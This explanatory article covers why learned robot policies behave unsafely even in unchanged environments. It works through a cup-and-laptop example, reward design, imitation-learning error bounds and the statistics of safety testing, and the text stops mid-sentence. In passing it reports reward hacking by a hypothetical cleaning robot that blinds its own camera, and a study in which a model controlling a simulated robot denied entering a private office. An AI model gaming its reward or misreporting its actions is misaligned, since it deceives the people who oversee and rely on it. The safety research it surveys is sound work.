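# Undesired behaviour in learned robot policies, and how training can reduce it

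## Learned robot policies and what counts as undesired behaviour

A robot policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers can write this rule by hand, as they do for a factory arm that repeats the same weld all day. Most robots at work are still single-purpose industrial machines, and Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of these machines at around five million. A learned policy instead comes from training, which adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network until the network moves the robot in ways that earn a high score or resemble recordings of people doing the job.

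Learning is attractive for tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as clearing a cluttered kitchen table, but it also means that nobody has specified what the robot will do. A learned policy can finish its task and still cause harm along the way, for example by delivering a cup of water but spilling some on a laptop near its path. Such harm is more likely in unfamiliar surroundings, but it also occurs in the surroundings the policy trained in, even when every part of the robot is working.

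### The loop of observation and action

A policy works in a loop. Cameras, joint sensors and touch sensors supply an observation. The policy uses it to compute an action, such as a target position for each joint, and the motors carry out the action. This changes the state of the world, for example by moving the arm and tilting the water in a cup it holds. The sensors then supply a new observation, and the loop repeats. An observation may reveal only part of the state. For example, a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026).

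The environment is everything the policy acts on: the objects and people around the robot, the physics that connects them, and the robot's own body. The body is included because a policy can send a command to a motor but cannot change how the motor responds to it. Gao and colleagues instead treat the body as separate from the environment. A fixed environment is one whose layout, physics, task and range of starting situations are the same in use as in training. The starting situation can still vary within that range. For example, a cup may start anywhere on the table if it also started anywhere on the table during training.

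Gao and colleagues also separate execution from training. During execution, new observations change the robot's next action but not the network's internal numbers, which change only during training. This matters for safety because a robot that soaks a laptop in the morning runs the same policy in the afternoon, unless somebody trains it further in between.

### Reward, return and three ways to get a policy

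To train by trial and error, engineers write a reward function, which gives a number at each step. A robot that sorts parcels might earn 1 for every parcel in the right bin and lose a little for every jerky movement. The return is the total of those numbers over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of *RL²-VLA* (2026), a paper on steering pretrained robot policies, a run of T steps with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on has the discounted return

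$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives at the tenth step counts as 10 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.1. With γ = 0.9, the same reward counts as about 3.9. The discount factor is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training and that the policy does not learn.

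Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The policy starts out more or less clumsy. It tries different actions, and the training program makes those that led to better-than-usual returns more probable. This cycle repeats many times, often in a simulator. Because chance affects every run, training raises the expected return, which is the average over many runs. The engineers specify what earns reward, and training finds a way for the robot to earn it.

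Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, so it needs no reward function. The demonstrations may come from a person steering the robot by remote control. The simplest form, which *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists as behaviour cloning, raises the probability that the policy will respond to each recorded observation with the action the demonstrator took. Mixed methods infer a reward function from the demonstrations and then use it to train the policy with reinforcement learning.

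A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup by the sink") into robot movements. As of 2025, the vast majority of these models had learned by imitation, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). The datasets are now large. Xiaomi (2026) first trained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model on 100,000 hours of manipulation recordings not tied to any particular robot body, from more than 1,700 kinds of setting. The company then trained the model further, which is called fine-tuning, on a smaller collection that included over 7,200 hours of its own robots tidying sofas and putting away kitchenware in real homes.

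### What the designers would reject

Undesired behaviour is anything the policy does that its designers would reject if they saw it, whether or not it completes the task. This is a human judgement that no sensor measures. Designers can train the policy only through a reward function or demonstrations, which are their attempt to express that judgement in numbers or examples. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) describes the reward as a proxy for what the designer prefers, and gives the example of a robot that learns to bring a person a cup but then drops it instead of handing it over.

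Unsafe behaviour is the subset of undesired behaviour that can injure people or damage objects or the robot. *NaviGait* (2025) notes that simple rewards such as "go forward" tend to produce walking that may be neither safe nor pleasant to look at. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes learned gaits that are stable but often look overly crouched or waste energy. Such a gait is undesired if the designer wanted a natural stride, but it is harmless. It would also be unsafe if the crouch damaged the knee motors by overheating them.

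A robot can break something without touching it. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can follow a collision-free path and still drag the pitcher off the table.

Neither definition requires zero risk, which no machine could achieve. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. In the terms used above, a risk is tolerable if the designers, knowing about it, would not reject it. A one-in-a-million chance of chipping a plate does not make a policy unsafe if its designers, knowing that figure, would accept it.

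The designers' judgement of what counts as undesired is the practical one to use here, because they decide whether a policy goes back for more training. One can fairly object that they are poor judges of this, since other people live with the robot, and the guide ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, not to the supplier's opinion. Designers also need to see more than a single run. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day.

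### Neighbouring problems with other causes

A broken part can cause the same spill on the laptop as a badly trained policy, but engineers had methods for dealing with broken parts long before robot learning. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how traditional safety engineering traces a hazard back to basic faults, such as a sticking valve, and adds spare or sturdier components. Engineers assumed that a system working as intended was safe. Autonomous cars and aircraft made that assumption doubtful, and engineers now assess the safety of the intended function, meaning whether the system does harm when nothing has failed. Undesired behaviour in a learned policy is a problem of this second kind, because an arm fitted with new, identical motors would still carry the cup along the same path.

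The distinction between component faults and undesired policy behaviour is less clear for perception. In a table of things that can go wrong while a robot carries a hot drink, Tsai and colleagues list failure to detect a person as a component fault. That is a hardware fault if the camera is dead, but if the camera works and the learned network still misses the person, the problem is in the policy, and further training may help.

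Harmful orders are also a separate matter. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a set of test tasks for robots, includes a plant-watering job with a power strip nearby. In the ordinary version, the robot is told to move the strip to a safe place and then water the flowers. In the hostile version, it is told to pour water on the strip. Designers would presumably reject obedience to that order, so it counts as undesired under the definition. But the harm comes from the request, and the natural defences are to refuse it or to restrict who may give commands. Screening instructions would not catch a different problem, in which a robot wets the power strip after a plain request to water the flowers. Suppliers still cannot blame the user for every bad instruction, because under the ISO/IEC guide they should plan for misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour.

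Robots can also have accidents during training. Trial and error means trying actions whose results are unknown, and on a real robot some of those actions can damage the robot or whatever is near it. Training in a simulator avoids most of this damage. Accidents during exploration also need a different remedy from undesired behaviour in a finished policy, because a robot that spills something after training is doing what it learned rather than experimenting. To prevent accidents during training, engineers can, for instance, program a helicopter to override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Some remedies for a finished policy require more practice on the real robot, which brings back exploration and its risk of accidents.

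### Two hard cases

A robot may carry a box through a doorway and put it in the right place, but dent the door on the way. A test that checks only the box would record a success. The behaviour is still undesired, because the designers would reject the dent, and unsafe, because the dent is damage to property. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household manipulation tasks, handles such cases by scoring every run twice, once for completing the task and once for keeping to a written safety rule. A run can then succeed safely, succeed unsafely, fail safely or fail unsafely. The dented door is an unsafe success, and Peng and colleagues found such runs when they tested current vision-language-action models. Designers want safe completion, which means finishing the task without causing damage.

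A robot that stands still and harms nothing is safe, but its behaviour is undesired if it was bought to move boxes. A test that counts only breakages would rank this robot first. Peng and colleagues therefore report separately the runs in which the arm never touches any object that matters to the task, and describe the clean record of those runs as "vacuous-safe".

However, standing still is harmless only if the robot starts from a harmless position. A policy that halts while the robot is carrying a heavy box can be unsafe, even though the robot does nothing afterwards. Tsai and colleagues similarly point out that a robot given a new task while still holding a drink has to secure the drink first.

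### From the cleaning robot to the cup

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an early and widely read discussion of the concern that a learning machine might do its job but damage its surroundings. Public discussion of AI accidents had until then focused largely on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this led to needless speculation and wanted problems that researchers could study through experiments. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems, and illustrated them with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

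"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five ways a cleaning robot can go wrong. It may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, which is a "negative side effect". It may switch off its vision to collect reward for seeing no mess, which is "reward hacking". It may throw out someone's belongings because checking with the owners often is impractical. It may put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop. It may also apply habits learned in one workplace to another where they are dangerous. Only the last problem requires the surroundings to change between training and use.

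For a fixed environment, the most important case is an example from Amodei and colleagues in which a robot must move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in the way. If reward comes only from moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so even a tiny gain on the task is enough to make the robot break something. The problem is the reward rather than a lack of skill, and Amodei and colleagues say that a wrong objective in general leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

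Bharadhwaj applies this idea to a robot arm that earns reward for placing a cup of water at the right spot on a table. That reward does nothing to prevent the arm from spilling water on electronics on the same table. A careful person might push the electronics aside before touching the cup, but the reward does not encourage the arm to do so. More recently, *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) used a simulated kitchen in which a robot carries a cup of water near a laptop. The main hazard there is water falling from above rather than a collision, so the region to avoid is the space over the laptop.

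Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of water from one end of a table to the other, with a laptop in between. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The environment, including the laptop's position, is the same in training and in use. The short route passes close to the laptop, takes 10 steps and has a 5% chance of a spill, meaning water on the laptop. The long route stays farther away, takes 16 steps and has a 0.1% chance of a spill. The arm receives a reward of 10 for delivering the cup and a penalty of 0.1 for each step of movement, which the engineers added to discourage dawdling. If it stands still, its reward is 0. A spill doesn't change the reward or prevent delivery, since the cup still arrives with some water in it. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

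| Choice | Steps | Chance of a spill | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, past the laptop | 10 | 5% | 10 − 10 × 0.1 = 9.0 |
| Long route, around it | 16 | 0.1% | 10 − 16 × 0.1 = 8.4 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A perfect learner, one that always finds the highest expected return, takes the short route. Over 1,000 deliveries it wets the laptop about 50 times, compared with about once on the long route. Suppose the designers would accept one spill in a thousand but not fifty. The short route is then unsafe behaviour, the long route is what they wanted, and standing still is undesired but harmless. The unsafe route still has an expected return 0.6 higher, because the long route loses that much reward over its six extra steps. Most tasks in *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark built around damage in household tasks, similarly offer an easy strategy that risks damage and a more careful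 one.

The chance of a spill does not affect the returns in the last column of the table. If it rose from 5% to 100%, the short route would still return 9.0. The obvious fix is to subtract something for each spill, though choosing how much takes some care. Even if the arm earned the 10 for delivery only when it spilled no water, the perfect learner would still take the short route past the laptop. Assuming the arm still travelled the whole route after a spill, the short route would return 0.95 × 10 − 1.0 = 8.5 on average, and the long one 0.999 × 10 − 1.6 = 8.39.

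The designers might not notice for a while either. If they watch ten deliveries by the short route before approving the policy, the chance that all ten stay dry is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

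## Why behaviour can be unsafe even when the environment never changes

A learned policy can cause harm in at least five ways even when its environment is the same as in training. The arm that carries a cup past the laptop, for example, does its damage at the table where it trained, without any of the new conditions that people often blame for robot accidents, such as an unfamiliar room or a person who walks in unexpectedly.

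### What a fixed environment rules out

A little notation makes the definition of a fixed environment exact. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe a run as

$$x_1 \sim D, \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$$

Here x_t is the state at step t, u_t is the action and π is the policy. D is the distribution of starting states, and f is the physics that turns a state and an action into the next state. The environment is fixed if D, f and the task are the same in use as in training. D specifies both which starting states can occur and how often. If the cup started right beside the laptop in one out of a hundred training runs, but starts there every morning in use, the environment has changed, even though that position also occurred in training.

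The definition rules out new objects, worn motors and the move from a simulator to a real robot. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers often train a robot in an isolated place where it cannot break anything important. Such a place probably has no people in it, so a robot that later works beside people also falls outside the definition. Few real robots meet the definition exactly, since motors wear and daylight changes. It is still a useful idealisation, because making the training environment more like the robot's workplace will not remove a cause of harm that is present even when the two are identical.

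The definition does not fix the states the robot passes through after the start, because they depend on the policy as well as on D and f. Two policies can therefore begin at the same table and end up in very different situations.

A video from July 2025 shows the kind of accident that the definition excludes. A Unitree H1, a humanoid robot weighing 47 kg, thrashes about while hanging from a crane, until the whole apparatus crashes down close to the technicians. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, quotes Cix Liv of the robot-combat company REK, who posted the clip and blamed human error: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A policy for standing and walking is normally trained with the robot's feet on the floor, where pushing with a leg moves the body. When the robot hangs in the air, the same push only swings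 the leg. The policy's corrections then fail to restore balance, and it may respond with bigger ones. This mechanism is plausible, but Liv did not describe it, and nobody had independently verified the clip when Ngo wrote. If Liv is right, the environment was not fixed, because the robot's contact with the ground had changed.

An earlier video, from May 2025, shows a different H1 flailing on a test frame near two engineers, and people easily confuse the two. Nobody has officially confirmed the cause of the May accident. heise online's *Malfunction* places it in an unidentified Chinese factory, reports no injuries and calls an error in the code the probable cause. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeats a different guess, that a tether on the robot's head made it register a fall, and notes that Unitree had confirmed nothing. So the May video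 is poor evidence for any theory of why learned policies fail. In a third incident, in December 2025, a smaller Unitree robot, the G1, kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*.

### The reward leaves out the harm

In the cup example, the short route past the laptop has a return of 9.0 and the long route 8.4, because a spill does not affect the reward. Held and colleagues treat return and damage as separate quantities. If a soaked laptop costs 1,000 euros, the expected damage per delivery is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 euros on the short route and 1 euro on the long one. Reinforcement learning on the original reward compares only the returns, so it favours the short route despite the greater expected damage.

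The two quantities can even conflict. Held and colleagues study robot arms that apply high torque (strong turning force) at the joints. Such an arm can damage itself, the object it is handling or something nearby. An arm limited to low torque takes longer over each task and earns less under many typical reward functions. A reward for speed therefore tends to favour high torque, and nothing in the reward offsets this unless the engineers have included a penalty for damage.

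Making a policy more skilled does not solve this problem and can make it worse. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) provides some evidence, using a benchmark of 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 safe ones for comparison. In one scene, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. The eight vision-language-action models tested almost never refused such instructions, but they caused little harm because they could rarely do the tasks at all. Fine-tuning them to do the tasks increased the harm they caused. Most models of this type learn by imitation rather than from a reward, but any training goal that counts only task success can have this effect, because a robot that learns to complete a hazardous task also becomes able to cause the harm that comes with it.

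### Training stops at a poor solution

Suppose the engineers now subtract 20 from the return for each spill. The short route returns 10 − 1.0 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.0 on average, and the long route returns 10 − 1.6 − 0.001 × 20 = 8.38. A perfect learner would take the long route, but actual training changes a policy a little at a time and keeps the changes that raise the return. Suppose a slight detour takes 12 steps and still has a 4.5% chance of a spill, because the cup still passes close to the laptop. It returns 10 − 1.2 − 0.9 = 7.9, which is worse than the short route. A policy that has already settled on the short route may therefore stay at this local optimum, where every small change lowers the return and only a large one would raise it.

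Standing still can also be a local optimum. Early in training, an arm might take 20 steps per run, deliver the cup in half of its runs and spill water on the laptop in 40% of them. Its average return would be 5 (deliveries) − 2 (steps) − 8 (spills) = −5, whereas standing still would return 0. Training may therefore teach the arm to stop moving before it has learned to carry a cup.

Rare harms are also difficult to train against. If a movement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it breaks nothing in 1,000 practice runs. A penalty that is never applied has no effect on what the policy learns, however large it is.

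Held and colleagues note that methods that penalise unsafe states, and increase the penalty during training, guarantee safety only at convergence, the point where further training no longer changes the policy. They were worried about damage during learning, but the guarantee is also missing if engineers stop training early because time or money has run out. It is also hard to tell whether training has finished well, because the return levels off in the same way whether the policy has found the best route or is stuck on a worse one.

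### The demonstrations contain bad moments

A policy trained by imitation also copies its demonstrators' faults, such as the shortcuts people take when they steer a robot arm by remote control. Suppose the training set has 100 recordings of cup deliveries, and in 30 of them the person took the short route past the laptop. If the short route leads to a spill in 5% of runs and the longer one in 0.1%, a policy that copied this mixture perfectly would spill in 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 1.57% of runs. That is about 16 spills in 1,000 deliveries, when the designers wanted no more than one.

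Removing the recordings that ended with a spill on the laptop would hardly help. Only one or two of the 30 risky recordings would be expected to show a spill. The other 28 or so look like successes, and the policy would still learn the risky route from them. Fixing flawed recordings requires targeting the bad moments themselves, regardless of how the run ended.

Imitation learning theory does not guarantee that a robot will do better than its demonstrator. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures a learned policy by the gap between its return and the demonstrator's, and stresses that the demonstrator's policy need not be good. More recordings from the same person can shrink this gap to zero, but the robot would then spill liquid on laptops as often as the demonstrator does.

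A policy can also learn unsafe behaviour from safe demonstrations. Suppose the robot passes the laptop on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the other half, always at a safe distance. A simple policy that minimises its average squared distance from the recorded actions will steer between the two routes, straight over the laptop. For this reason, engineers often use diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise in several stages and can represent both routes without averaging them.

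### The robot cannot perceive what matters

Sometimes a robot's sensors do not supply the information it needs to act safely. Suppose the robot carries opaque cups, and its camera views them from the side. A full cup and a half-full cup produce the same image, so the policy has to treat them alike. If most cups are half full, a quick movement that suits them may earn the highest average return even though it spills water from the full ones. Longer training cannot teach the policy to distinguish cups that look identical to it. The engineers would have to add a sensor, such as one that measures weight, or accept a slower movement for every cup.

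In other cases the camera shows the hazard, but the policy does not respond to it. *HazardArena* (2026) tests this by pairing each safe scene with a closely matched dangerous one and recording how far a robot policy gets with the action in each. On several tasks, the policies committed to the action about as often in the dangerous scene as in the safe one. The rates were 78% and 80% on "insert outlet", and 65% and 72% on "contaminate dogbowl". Even a low rate of completed harm would not show that a policy is safe, because the policy may attempt the dangerous action and fail through lack of skill.

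Anthropic published a broader test in December 2026. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) gave the company's five latest generally available Claude models six everyday scenarios, both as hypotheticals in text and in simulations where the models controlled a robot. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, a failure more of honesty than of perception, because it knew or suspected that it had gone in.

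Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed their scenarios to expose failures, and they warn that the results do not reflect real-world rates. The results do not show, for example, that a household robot running Haiku 5.5 would hand over a knife three times in ten. The models were also general-purpose and not built for robots, so the study did not test a policy in its own training environment. It does show that a model can answer correctly about a scene described to it but act wrongly when it has to work out the scene from images. Keeping the scene constant would not fix this, because a model that fails to recognise a toddler in an image will probably fail again when shown the same image.

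Perception is only part of the explanation, though. *Look Before You Jump In* also tested twelve vision-language models, which take in images and text. The models steered the robot by calling ready-made movement tools. When asked directly, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions to be risky, but when controlling the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. Harm was most common when the hazard appeared only in the image. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard, which fits a failure of perception. In the other half, the model mentioned at least one of them, and harm still followed.

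*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found that models often recognise a hazard and still act unsafely. It tested six vision-language models on eleven laboratory and household tasks, in settings that ranged from chat questions about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. Over 11,480 episodes, the rate of hazardous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator, mostly because of models with openly downloadable weights. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. The models also gave way to an operator's objections about twice as often when controlling a robot as they did in chat. Better cameras or image recognition would do little for a robot that has already identified the danger, so training has to separately address how the robot acts on what it recognises.

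### Small errors lead to states the policy rarely practised

A demonstrator who carries a cup well keeps it upright, so the recordings contain few examples of a tilted cup. When the learned policy makes a small error and tilts the cup, it has almost no training data for that state, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the cup tilts further. The table, the physics and the starting positions are the same as in training. The policy's own actions led to the unfamiliar states, whereas in the H1 incident the handlers put the robot in one.

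Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can make the cost of a run grow with the square of its length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let a run have T steps, each with a cost between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as a step can be). Let J(π) be the expected total cost under the learned policy and J(π*) the expected total cost under the demonstrator. Finally, let ε be the chance that the learned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

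$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal argument for the square. Until its first error, the policy is in states that the demonstrator also visited, so it errs with probability ε at each step. The chance that the first error comes exactly at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because the policy has to get the previous t − 1 steps right. In the worst case the robot never recovers, and it pays the full cost of 1 for each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain, counting the step with the error. Adding up all the possible moments for the first error gives

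$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1) \;=\; \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; T^2\epsilon$$

Take an error rate of 0.001 and a run of 100 steps, which is ten seconds for an arm that receives ten commands a second. The bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 lost steps. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps, a hundredth of the bound. The bound is somewhat loose, since the sum on the left is about 4.9. Individual runs differ widely from that average. About 90% contain no error and lose no steps, while the rest lose about 51 steps each. Someone who watches only a few runs will therefore most likely see no errors.

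The extra cost depends heavily on whether the robot can recover from an error. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, in which the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 5, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.5. For this bound, ε must be the error rate in the states that the learned policy itself visits, which ordinary recordings do not cover. Human corrections given while the robot runs can supply the missing examples. A tilted cup can be set upright within a step or two, but harmful errors, such as spilling water into the laptop, often cannot be undone.

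Later papers differ on how bad the growth is in practice. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid growth proportional to T², even one that can consult the demonstrator during training. Foster and colleagues assume that one network chooses the actions at every step and that training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network heavily for giving a low probability to the demonstrator's action. Many modern systems meet both assumptions. If the demonstrator also always responds to the same state in the same way, the gap to the demonstrator grows in proportion to T rather than T². In their experiment with a simulated two-legged walker, with returns rescaled so that runs of different lengths could be compared, the gap did not grow with the length of the run.

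The T²ε bound counts any action that differs from the expert's as an error, which makes it uninformative for robots with continuous actions. A chess program can pick exactly the move that an expert picked, but a robot arm that copies a joint angle will nearly always be off by some fraction of a degree, so its error rate ε is close to 1. T²ε is then larger than T, the highest cost a run can have. Simchowitz and colleagues analysed continuous actions directly and found that the error of smooth, deterministic policies can grow exponentially with the length of the run, rather than with its square. This can happen even when the physics by itself damps out disturbances. Their proof uses two possible environments that the demonstrations do not distinguish. Actions that keep one stable destabilise the other, so the learner cannot imitate well and be safe in both.

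This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid it. These include demonstrations that cover a wider range of states, diffusion policies, and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions before it uses a new observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) explains that chunking can help because early in a run the robot has had less time to drift away from the training data. The policy may therefore predict a later action more accurately from an early observation than from a late one.

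Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small action errors into twelve manipulation tasks and tracked whether they grew or shrank. States where an error clearly shrank were rare, and growth was common among the states where the direction could be measured. Letting the policy compute a new plan after the disturbance rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. These results suggest that the walker experiment is too optimistic a guide to robot arms. They don't show that errors usually grow exponentially, since Goyal measured the effects of small disturbances and not whole failed runs.

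This problem is less severe in policies trained by reinforcement learning, because they practise in the states that their own errors lead to. It can still occur, because once the arm has settled on a smooth way of carrying the cup, it seldom tips the cup during training and so gets little experience of what to do when that happens.

### "It was tested where it will work, so it is safe"

A natural response to all five causes is that testing will catch them. If the environment never changes, engineers can watch the robot in the place where it will work and approve it if nothing goes wrong. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

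1. The robot will work in the same environment in which it was tested.
2. The test runs are a fair sample of the runs it will do in use.
3. The testers would have noticed any harm.
4. There were enough test runs for a clean record to rule out a high rate of harm.
5. Any rate of harm that the tests could not rule out is acceptable.

If the environment never changes, the robot works in the same conditions in which it was tested, but the test results remain valid only if the robot stays the same too. Gao and colleagues point out that changing how often the policy issues commands, or how many past observations it receives, changes the system under test. A software update that makes a robot arm respond faster can therefore make the old test results irrelevant, even if the kitchen where it works hasn't changed.

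It is less certain that the test runs are a fair sample. Gao and colleagues also note that trials on a robot may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Two hundred deliveries of one mug in one afternoon are closer to a thorough test of that mug than to two hundred independent tests of cup-carrying. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects. Such claims should be judged by the number of objects tested, however many times the robot handles each one.

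The testers also have to look for harm by counting safe completions instead of delivered cups. Even then, they will catch only the harms they have thought of.

The argument most often fails because there are too few runs. If a policy fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, and it is the highest failure rate consistent with the clean record at this confidence level. The last column below shows what this rate would mean for a robot that does 500 runs a day.

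| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 129 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 70 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 29 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

After twenty trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A robot that takes the short route, with its 5% chance of a spill, would pass a twenty-trial test 36% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure.

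A lower standard of proof requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying the reliability of learned policies, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The number rises if any episodes fail, and rises steeply when the policy's actual failure rate is close to the limit. In the cup example, one spill during the test would raise the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 runs to 473. Even a good policy may need the extra runs, since the long route spills only once in a thousand runs but still has a 26% chance of at least one spill in 299.

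To find out whether a remedy has worked, engineers have to compare two policies, which is harder still. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* discusses an example in which each policy had twenty trials and their success rates differed by 18 percentage points. There was still more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy with the lower score was actually better. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy, under the usual statistical conventions.

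Even a well-measured failure rate may be too high. The designers in the cup example were content with one spill in a thousand deliveries. If the arm carries three cups a day, that means a wet laptop about once a year. At 500 runs a day, the same 0.1% rate means one failure every two days, or about 180 a year. Because damage adds up over runs, designers need to know how much the robot will work before they can say what rate they would accept.

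### What repeated testing can do

The best reply is that these objections apply to small tests, and a fixed environment makes large ones possible. A robot that does 500 runs a day completes 299 trials in less than a day and 2,995 in six. Early trials count as much as later ones because the environment hasn't changed between them. This reply is probably enough for harms as mild as a wet table. It is weaker where each failure is expensive or could hurt someone, since the testers would have to risk the harm to measure it.

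Simulation reduces that risk, but it does not always save much work on the real robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that combines real and simulated trials. The method needs up to a quarter fewer real trials when the real and simulated results agree closely, but it saves none when they are unrelated.

Testers can also search for failures deliberately. *ROBOGATE* (2026) samples different conditions to find the failure boundary, where a policy's expected success rate drops to 50%, and builds a model of how likely failure is in any given configuration. Building this model is worthwhile only if the environment stays the same long enough for someone to use it. The method suits frequent failures better than rare ones, because a route that spills 5% of the time is far from the 50% boundary, on the side that looks like success. *ROBOGATE* also requires zero collisions for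 a policy to pass, but how strong this evidence of safety is again depends on the number of runs.

In a fixed environment, engineers can put the cup back where it was and run the policy again. The second run often repeats the first, but not reliably enough for one clean rerun to show that a fault has gone. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks in which general-purpose AI models control robots, reran instances that a model had failed and compared the outcomes of pairs of runs. They matched in 54 of 60 pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

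Engineers can diagnose a failure that they can repeat. If the arm keeps passing close to the laptop, they can steer it along the long route by hand and calculate the return under the reward they used in training. If the long route scores lower than the short one, as it does with 8.4 against 9.0, the reward is at fault and more training will only reinforce the behaviour. If the long route scores higher, as it does with the penalty of 20 for each spill, the policy is stuck on a lower-scoring route, and the engineers should look at how they trained it. If the arm was trained by imitation, they can check whether the recordings contain the same shortcut. If they don't, the engineers can compare the camera images from good and bad runs to find the step at which the arm first left the states that the demonstrator had visited.

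## Adjusting hyperparameters

The least disruptive remedy is to retrain the policy with different hyperparameters but the same reward and demonstrations, so that nobody has to write a new description of the task. There are many hyperparameters to try, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the size of each update, the batch size and the depth of the network among the typical ones.

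Settings affect behaviour in different ways. The discount factor can change which route past the laptop has the highest return, and a speed limit rules out some movements altogether. The learning rate only affects how well training finds the behaviour with the highest return. An engineer who adjusts the wrong kind of setting can spend weeks without making the policy safer.

### Settings that change what training aims for

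The discount factor determines how much a late consequence counts. Suppose a spill costs 20, as before, but registers only 30 steps after the water lands, because the water takes that long to seep through the keyboard to a moisture sensor. To keep the arithmetic simple, only this penalty is discounted, and only for the delay. The expected returns are then

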